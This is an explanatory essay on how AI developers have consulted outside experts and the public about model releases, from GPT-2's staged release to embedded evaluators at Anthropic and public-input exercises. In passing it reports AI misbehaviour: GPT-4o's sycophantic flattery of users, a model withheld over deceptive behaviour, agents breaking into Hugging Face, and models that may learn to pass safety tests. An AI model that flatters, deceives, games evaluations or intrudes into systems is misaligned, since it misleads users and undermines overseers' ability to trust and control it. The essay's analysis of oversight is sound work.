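In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, but at first published only the smallest. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and mass-produce abusive posts, according to its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company released the larger versions in steps over the next nine months.

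| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and a detector for GPT-2's text |

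OpenAI hoped to observe the effects of each model size and to give the public time to become a little less trusting of what they read.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. At Cornell University, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's news stories. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use the model. A group at the University of Oregon looked for biases in its writing, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the model's text after it was trained further on a particular subject.

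Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, let it write the rest, and picked out the most readable attempts. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selection with an automatic filter, because anyone producing propaganda in bulk would probably do the same. The 1.5-billion version was still better than the 774-million one, but the difference was smaller than between the 774-million and 355-million versions. Some readers also noticed mistakes in a story but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

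These findings gave OpenAI reasons both to release the largest version and to hold it back. Publishing it would add little danger if it was only slightly more convincing than the version already in circulation, but even a clumsy model could deceive people if readers forgave its errors. When OpenAI described the early Cornell results in August, it said that those results and similar research made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

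The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies learned the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly. GROVER, a detector they tested on the output, caught only a small share of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing. An investigator could therefore become suspicious of an account if GROVER flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts.

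In August, OpenAI had said that a practical detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. No detector met that standard when the largest version came out. OpenAI's detector, released in November, was about 95% accurate on text from that version. If it misjudged human and machine text equally often, a website that ran it on a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them.

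OpenAI had said in August that it planned to publish that version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change its mind. Neither did. Its staff had watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but most of them seemed to lack the skills, and there was minimal evidence of actual misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could easily have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group. It also pointed to useful applications, such as tools that complete computer code or correct grammar, and to what it had learned from its partners. It argued that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because it had already described the model and anyone determined enough could build their own.

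By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to demonstrate that they could. They may have affected the final release more than any of the official partners, because the students didn't need OpenAI's permission, and withholding the original protected fewer people once a similar model was public.

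OpenAI says it used the partners' advice. It had decided to withhold the larger versions before any of the partners reported, so they did not cause the nine-month delay, but the delay gave them time to do their research. It is impossible to know whether a more alarming result would have stopped the last release.

### Who had no part in the GPT-2 decision

For a research laboratory in 2019, OpenAI consulted fairly widely about GPT-2. Besides its partners, it talked to other AI researchers, security experts, defence and intelligence policymakers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists working on online abuse. It also discussed the model in Congress. The activists and companies could speak from some experience about people GPT-2 might harm.

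OpenAI's account mentions no process for asking the public whether to release the model. Members of the public took part in the Cornell research, but they only rated the credibility of articles, including machine-written ones, and had no way to tell OpenAI not to release the model. In the report, the wider public's role is to adapt to whatever OpenAI released.

Toby Shevlane studied the episode in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. He treats staged release as an attempt to change the field's rules about who gets access to knowledge. AI researchers normally published their models along with their papers so that others could check and build on them. Under those rules, he writes, powerful systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated as scientific objects rather than hazardous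 machines. People who wanted to restrict access met resistance from other researchers and the field's institutions.

Shevlane distinguishes four visions of the relationship between science and society. In the first, scientists produce knowledge and society benefits. In the second, scientists have little power and society determines what a technology does. In the third, society is a threat to science, so researchers need to manage public perceptions of AI. In the fourth, society helps decide who gets access.

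These visions lead to different reasons for consulting people about GPT-2. A researcher who thinks society simply benefits from knowledge would see withholding the model as a loss that needs a strong justification. One who thinks society determines the effects of knowledge would want to warn journalists and websites early, and OpenAI's hope that delaying the release would give people time to adapt fits this view. A researcher who fears a public backlash might consult people mainly to calm them. Only a researcher who sees society as a decision-maker would give the public a say in whether OpenAI released the model, which the company did not do in 2019.

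### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, and it used outside experts mainly as testers. Between finishing training in August 2022 and launching the model in March 2023, it gave early versions to more than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, and asked them to look for dangerous behaviour. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had used their findings to strengthen the safeguards. For example, it trained GPT-4 to refuse more requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. This use of their findings puts the testers on the third step of the scale.

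The testers had less influence over whether and when to launch. OpenAI noted that taking part didn't mean endorsing its deployment plans. It also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the effect. The system card reports this advice but doesn't mention a six-month delay in response.

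One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not test the version that OpenAI launched. The team that did this work later became METR, an independent nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

### When users liked GPT-4o and testers did not

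On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, it published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

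These testers were OpenAI staff, so this was internal deliberation rather than expert consultation. Outside experts could still face the same difficulty. If a psychologist tries a model for an afternoon and finds it ingratiating, the company can weigh that one impression against thousands of positive user ratings. Those ratings may also be misleading, because people often enjoy flattery that does them no good. One of the update's changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought might have contributed to the problem.

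OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability and deception could now block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. Its decision in 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deceptive behaviour, was consistent with that promise. But the promise gives testers no veto, and OpenAI still decides how serious their unease has to be to block a launch.

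### The well-being council and adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI set up a permanent group of outside advisers on ChatGPT's effects on people. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members as researchers and experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that the eight members came from institutions including Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", without specifying to whom.

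Within hours of the council's launch, Altman announced an adult mode that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. This surprised his staff, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. Altman defended the idea by writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." Any advice the council gave in its official capacity would therefore come after the announcement.

The council opposed it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, also drawing on the Journal, reports that all eight members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One member cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot. OpenAI kept developing the feature. At one point its system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which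 could have given them access.

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. The company wanted to concentrate on other products first, and internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. Those concerns may have included the council's warnings, but the warnings may have made little difference compared with a faulty age check and a crowded schedule. The evidence therefore supports describing the council's role only as advisory.

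The council's members had a clearer effect on other features. OpenAI had consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council's experts with helping on a feature that lets adults designate a trusted contact. As with GPT-4, the experts found it easier to improve a product's safeguards than to affect whether OpenAI offered it. This may be partly because safeguards help a company launch with fewer problems, whereas following advice not to launch can mean giving up the product.

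### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". That month's White House accord also called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how evaluators should work or what they could publish.

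Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported on 13 October that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company staff would have observed the evaluators at work. Another would have barred anyone placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. One source said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

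Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while establishing a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removed confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. But Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This could give the company a good deal of control if it decided what was confidential.

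Two days after the report, Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that outsiders with deep access could make it publicly accountable for decisions whose full basis it couldn't safely publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

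Anthropic set out three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the first level, where it is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. A new evaluator therefore has to satisfy the company it is examining before it can publish without the company's approval. A cautious evaluator might soften its first report for that reason, even if nobody at Anthropic asked it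 to.

A separate METR project soon gave some idea of how redaction works in practice. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's contribution to the research explained much of the increase.

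METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also publicly disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed its early warning threshold. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It added that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much development was accelerating.

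METR could publish these conclusions, but it said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and said that readers of the public version would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was speeding up the research were commercially valuable and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but either could justify the same cuts, so an outsider who sees a blacked-out page can't tell whether Anthropic was trying to protect the public or its own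 commercial interests.

In September, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why conclusions alone might not be enough. Accountants can certify a company's books because they broadly agree on how to check them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass the test. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop good standards while they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. Her argument is stronger for evidence about whether a model is under control than for a recipe that would let a competitor train a dangerous model sooner, though METR's work suggests that one set of documents can contain both.

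Within weeks of METR's report, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. The findings may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

### What gave experts influence

None of the experts in these cases could veto a release.

| Experts | Highest step the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
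|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's research partners, 2019 | Advice | Whether a worse finding would have stopped the final release |
| GPT-4's outside testers, 2022–23 | A change to the safeguards | Whether the forecasters' advice affected the launch date |
| GPT-4o's testers, 2025, all OpenAI staff | Advice | How strongly they objected |
| OpenAI's well-being council, 2025–26 | Advice on adult mode, and a part in shaping other features | Whether its warnings contributed to the postponement |
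| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Advice | Whether its findings contributed to the training delay |

Timing accounts for some of the differences. GPT-2's partners could study the largest version while it was still private. In May 2026, by contrast, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, had been on the market since February. Anthropic could still have restricted it, but withdrawing a product from paying customers is harder than postponing its release. Waiting for good evidence, however, gives competitors time to catch up, since Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

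Experts also need enough access to notice when information is missing. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Less experienced investigators might have published findings based on the data they received first.

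Developers chose all of these experts and can choose not to invite them back. METR's position is better than most because it takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide access and free use of their models, which METR needs for its work. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback led them to edit the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

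*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published something unflattering. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes another remedy, which is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk, so it would have a strong reason to look for faults. But it could ignore harms that don't lead to claims, such as a gradual loss of trust in phone calls, for which nobody can sue.

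The right to publish gives experts influence even when they can't persuade the company. Kreps and McCain described their GPT-2 findings in *Foreign Affairs* months before the final release, so anyone could have cited them to oppose it. The well-being council's objections reached the public through a newspaper investigation. If OpenAI had agreed to let the council publish its advice, the company would have had to defend adult mode against eight named specialists during development. But advisers may speak more bluntly in private, and a company that expects public criticism may ask fewer awkward questions. A short delay before publication could preserve some of that frankness.

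Developers don't have to reply even to published advice. McCandlish answered METR on the day its report came out, and OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision within about a week, but each company chose whether to respond and which points to address. The clearest contrast is with Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He has much the same kind of expertise as many outside evaluators, but his committee can halt a release, which none of the experts the company only consulted could do.

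## What developers have asked the public, and what came of the answers

Developers promised the public a say in AI years before they asked for its views. The New Atlantis recounts that in 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* about a plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect the members of a board that would govern AI. *Sam Altman, then and now*, by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, also quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. When Marcus revived the quotation in May 2024, the company had just announced a safety committee that included Altman.

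Altman has also described an alternative in which representatives of governments and trusted international institutions would write a document for AI developers to follow. The public would be involved only through their governments. The document would also cover less than a governance board could, since it would set out only what an AI system should do, shouldn't do and must never touch.

In February 2023, OpenAI made the promise most closely related to release decisions. Its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* said the company was starting to seek public input on how its systems behave, on ways of disclosing AI use, such as watermarks, and on "our deployment policies more broadly". The last phrase could mean the rules for using a released model or the rules for deciding whether to release one. That spring, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that everyone affected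 by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops. In May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* went further, saying that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on involving residents in urban renewal, published a simple way to judge such promises. Her article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. The table applies the ladder's eight rungs to Larkfield's voice-copying model.

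| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it might mean at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Citizen power | A board elected by the public runs the release process |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | A panel of citizens can cancel the launch |
| Partnership | Citizen power | The company and the panel must agree on the terms of release |
| Placation | Tokenism | A few citizens sit on a committee whose advice the company can reject |
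| Consultation | Tokenism | The company surveys 2,000 adults and then decides |
| Informing | Tokenism | The company publishes a leaflet about the launch |
| Therapy | Non-participation | The company holds meetings to calm people's fears |
| Manipulation | Non-participation | A hand-picked panel approves a launch the company has already decided on |

Uptake, the traceable effect of input on a decision, is separate from power over that decision. If Larkfield redesigned its model after a survey, the survey would still be only consultation, because the company was free to ignore the results. Larkfield could also give a panel power, such as a veto, that the panel never uses.

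The method a company uses is also a poor guide to how much power participants have. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) sorted the methods that AI companies mentioned to them into Arnstein's three groups. They put surveys under non-participation, although Arnstein counted attitude surveys as consultation. They put citizens' juries under citizen power, but a jury belongs in a lower group if the company can disregard its verdict.

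Eric Corbett, Emily Denton and Sheena Erete applied the ladder to published AI projects in *Power and Public Participation in AI* (2023). They were concerned that a project can involve many people without giving them any control over the outcome. Their approach suits developers' own public input exercises, because the announcements usually lead with the number of participants.

### Asking which risks matter

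In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in technology, surveyed 1,000 Americans about the risks of AI. It recruited them to match the national population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant it would join a discussion with some participants and respond to the results, but did not promise to act on them.

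In the survey described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when making AI safe for the public. They could write their own endings and also chose between pairs of endings, which the survey software ranked by how often each was chosen. The organisers supplied 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44, including the top five. The top-ranked ending was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too much on something they don't understand. Sufficient regulation ranked second, and getting rid of regulations ranked last.

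The organisers asked participants what to test and planned to use the answers to choose which risks to build tests for. But participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every category of risk.

The organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, such as a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This was a sensible rule for a survey meant to guide testing, but it meant that people who opposed releasing any model could not vote for a statement expressing that view. The ranking is therefore not evidence that the public wanted development to continue.

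OpenAI then met six participants, chosen from the first volunteers to reply. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which had left people unable to find their way from memory, and worried that she was already losing the habit of thinking for herself. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing, pointed to work it was already doing, and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. In its written response, OpenAI did not name any decision that the survey had changed. About 18 months later, the company launched the GPT-4o update that flattered users without a test for sycophancy, which can make people trust a model too much.

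### Asking how a chatbot should behave

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams grants of $100,000 each to design a democratic process, which it defined as one where a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report within about three months. Teams could ask participants, for example, whether an AI assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support. OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour because it could then compare versions of a model with and without a recommended change. It said the results would not be binding, and that finding better ways to get answers mattered more than the answers themselves.

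OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the findings of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants across 113 countries. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and a majority vote gave them results they strongly disliked. Several teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, so a company that surveyed an online panel about a launch might overestimate public support.

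OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team, whose stated task was to build public input on model behaviour into the company's systems. OpenAI had called for strong public oversight of deployment decisions eight months earlier, but its plan did not mention those decisions.

Anthropic linked people's answers to a model more directly. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a version of its constitution, the principles it uses to train Claude. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company invited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted on proposed rules and added their own through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*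 (2023) reports that the organisers turned the results into 75 principles and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on this experiment, reports that the public's model showed less social bias than the other and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic did not use the public's constitution in its product, but in March 2024 it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic chose which principle to keep, but outsiders could at least trace that principle to public input.

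In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it in small groups online, put questions to experts and then answered the survey again. Meta had used the same format the year before for bullying in virtual reality. Most participants in the 2023 forum accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or seem human, as long as users know this. Outsiders can't easily connect the answers to any particular change in Meta's products. The forum also didn't cover the company's most disputed release decision at the time, letting people download the weights of its Llama models.

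In 2025, the Stanford lab organised an industry-wide forum with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Participants in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. They were more willing to trust agents with low-stakes tasks than with sensitive ones. A shared forum lets companies split the cost and spares the public from answering the same questions for each one. It may also make each company feel less responsible for acting on the answers.

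### Changing the Model Spec

OpenAI's largest published exercise concerned the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), it published the results of a study of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

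Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, saw between five and 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI told an AI model to rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, least often on political, sexual and conspiracy-related content.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. It measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI had also trained that model on data related to human preferences, so its judgments might have matched people's partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged both problems.

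Where people and the model disagreed, researchers and another AI system drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the drafts reflected what they meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, says that OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. Participants had supported allowing political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of large-scale targeted persuasion. It also postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

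OpenAI had a fair reason for not simply following the rankings. Participants compared replies to one request at a time, and most probably weren't thinking about what would happen if millions of people got similar replies. But a company that designs a study this way can nearly always say afterwards that the participants missed the wider risks. OpenAI said it had set some proposals aside "based on principle or feasibility", which is similar to Arnstein's description of placation as letting citizens advise while the powerful decide whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.

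Less than two months after OpenAI postponed the erotica proposal, Altman announced the adult mode that the company's well-being council opposed. Participants had supported something close to it, so OpenAI's decisions went against both the participants and the council at different times.

In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further study of the same participants' answers. The researchers wanted to know why people preferred one reply to another. Participants rated, on a scale from −10 to 10, statements about what a good reply should do, and could add their own. The researchers published all of the roughly 15,000 usable statements they collected on 986 requests, along with a shorter list of up to four compatible statements per request.

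Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the statements could predict people's preferences, using new replies and 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. People preferred the reply that fitted the statements better a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The short list is easier to use but leaves out some disagreements. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The short list includes neither request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offered the data as a research tool and did not claim that it had changed a model.

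### Nobody was asked about a launch

All of these exercises dealt with how AI should behave or which risks matter. No developer used any of them to ask whether to release a particular model.

| Exercise | Subject | Clearest published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | Which risks matter | A written response from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Rules for model behaviour | A new team working on public input |
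| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Rules for a chatbot | One principle in the constitution for Claude 3 |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | None that outsiders can readily trace |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | Replies on contested subjects | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum, 2025 | What AI agents should do | None that outsiders can readily trace |
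| OpenAI's follow-up study, 2026 | Reasons for preferring a reply | A public dataset |

These exercises all count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, though the Model Spec study borders on placation, the next rung up. Anthropic's exercise had more effect than Meta's, but neither company gave up any power to decide.

A few cases come close to being exceptions. In the 2023 risk survey, participants ranked a plan to understand the harms of new AI tools after release 22nd out of 136. The ranking concerns release in general, not which models should be released. OpenAI also asked people whether ChatGPT should offer erotica, which is partly a question about making a feature available, but OpenAI framed it as a question about how ChatGPT should reply.

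Public input came closest to affecting a release in the grant programme. OpenAI's suggested questions included whether models that understand images should identify people's race, emotions or names. OpenAI was preparing such a product, and the public's answer could have affected the form in which it was released. But OpenAI began offering image understanding in ChatGPT in late September 2023, before the teams' reports were due on 20 October.

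A company may have asked the public about a launch without disclosing that it did, but it would have had little reason to keep a favorable answer private.

### What participation looks like from inside

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people working at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023 to find out why companies involve the public so little. Most of the company staff thought public participation was good in itself or would lead to technology that benefits society. Some also said that understanding people's needs helps a company build products that more people will buy. Others were frustrated that this commercial reason was probably the only one shareholders would accept.

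The interviewees described many obstacles. Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, so it tended to happen when one team ran into a problem, and other teams rarely heard about it. Few staff had training in social science or experience working with communities. Publishing the results could give away commercial information or attract criticism. Some held back because they didn't want to exploit people. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

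The method that AI company staff mentioned most often to Groves and colleagues was asking people outside the company for advice, usually specialists rather than members of the public. Few could describe a participatory project they had worked on themselves. The researchers concluded that the companies' efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide, and had little lasting effect.

The twelve interviews can't represent the whole industry, and the researchers didn't reach every major company. They sent 47 direct invitations, and 12 people explicitly declined. Most of those who agreed already had an interest in participation, so the sample probably made companies look more active than they were. Even these interviewees struggled to name examples of participation, so there probably weren't many.

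Much of this has since changed, although participants still lack power. ChatGPT came out halfway through the interviews, and nearly all the exercises described above came later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published their methods and results, which is more than the interviewees expected of their employers. OpenAI also created a team for public input, which had previously been one of policy researcher Lama Ahmad's responsibilities, along with outside testing and auditing.

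Interviewees also found it hard to consult people about general-purpose AI, because nobody could say where or how it would be used. One project that discussed AI in broad terms produced nothing the company found useful. This obstacle may matter less for release decisions than for the subjects companies have chosen, because a launch gives people something more definite to consider. Larkfield could show its 2,000 adults the voice model, the results of its fraud tests and a proposed release date. A model that does almost everything would still be hard to explain, but a company could describe its most worrying capabilities, which are usually what make its release controversial, in an afternoon.

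### Participation for show, or a small start

Critics call it participation washing when an organisation consults people mainly to look responsible. The interviewees in *Going public* worried about it, and OpenAI named it as a danger in its own call for grant proposals. The VentureBeat headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* raised the same suspicion about the grants. The companies chose the subjects, none of which could have prevented a launch. They also designed the questions and kept the right to reject the answers.

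The developers' defence is that in 2023 nobody had an established method for turning the views of thousands of people into instructions for an AI model, so it made sense to practise on small questions and to avoid binding the company to the results of an untried process. OpenAI also presented its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* justifies working on Anthropic's constitution on the practical ground that written principles let the public steer a model's behaviour directly.

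Much of the published work also looks too candid to be just for show. OpenAI said which proposals it had rejected, listed the weaknesses of its method and released its data so that others could check its conclusions. It brought in serious outside advisers, including the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has long argued for giving ordinary citizens more power. Staff can be sincere about such work even if their employer values it mainly for publicity.

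The defence explains the early choices better than the later ones. The methods have improved since 2023, and participants now come from more countries, but the subject of the consultations has hardly changed. A company also does not need new training techniques to act on the public's view of a launch, because it can decide not to launch if the public is opposed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how it behaves. That is a large claim, given that the results go to internal reviewers.

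Developers have better reasons for not consulting the public about releases. Asking thousands of people about an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities to competitors and criminals. Participants can compare four replies in a few minutes, but they would need much longer to understand the questions about risk that a launch raises. A company might also reasonably think, as Himmelreich does, that release decisions belong to public institutions. These reasons support careful design or legislation, but they don't explain why OpenAI said in 2023 that it was seeking public input on its deployment policies and then published so little evidence of having done so.

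### Why user feedback is not public participation

Developers collect far more information from users than from any survey. They record how people use a model, count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. OpenAI has argued that releasing models gradually brought people into the conversation about AI more effectively than would have been possible without first-hand experience of it. The argument has some merit, because a teacher who has marked 30 essays written by ChatGPT knows things about it that she could not have told anyone in advance.

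But a conversation that starts with a launch comes too late to affect whether the launch happens. Users' behaviour also doesn't show whether they think a model should be released. Someone who uses Larkfield's model to record a birthday message shows that she finds it useful, but not whether she thinks it should be available to fraudsters. Most users don't know which of their clicks the company counts, so their clicks can't be treated as opinions.

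Ratings leave out the people who dislike a product most. Suppose 1,000 people try Larkfield's model and 400 dislike it so much that they quit without rating it. If 540 of the remaining 600 rate it highly, the company can report 90% approval, although only 54% of those who tried it approved. Neither figure includes people who are affected by the model but don't use it, such as a pensioner who gets a fraudulent call. Even honest ratings can mislead, as they did when GPT-4o flattered its users.

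Early testers come closer to participating, because they see a model before launch and can describe what worries them. However, companies normally choose them from existing or likely customers and ask them how well the product works. Larkfield could instead invite people who might be defrauded and ask them whether to launch, but that would be a consultation rather than product testing.

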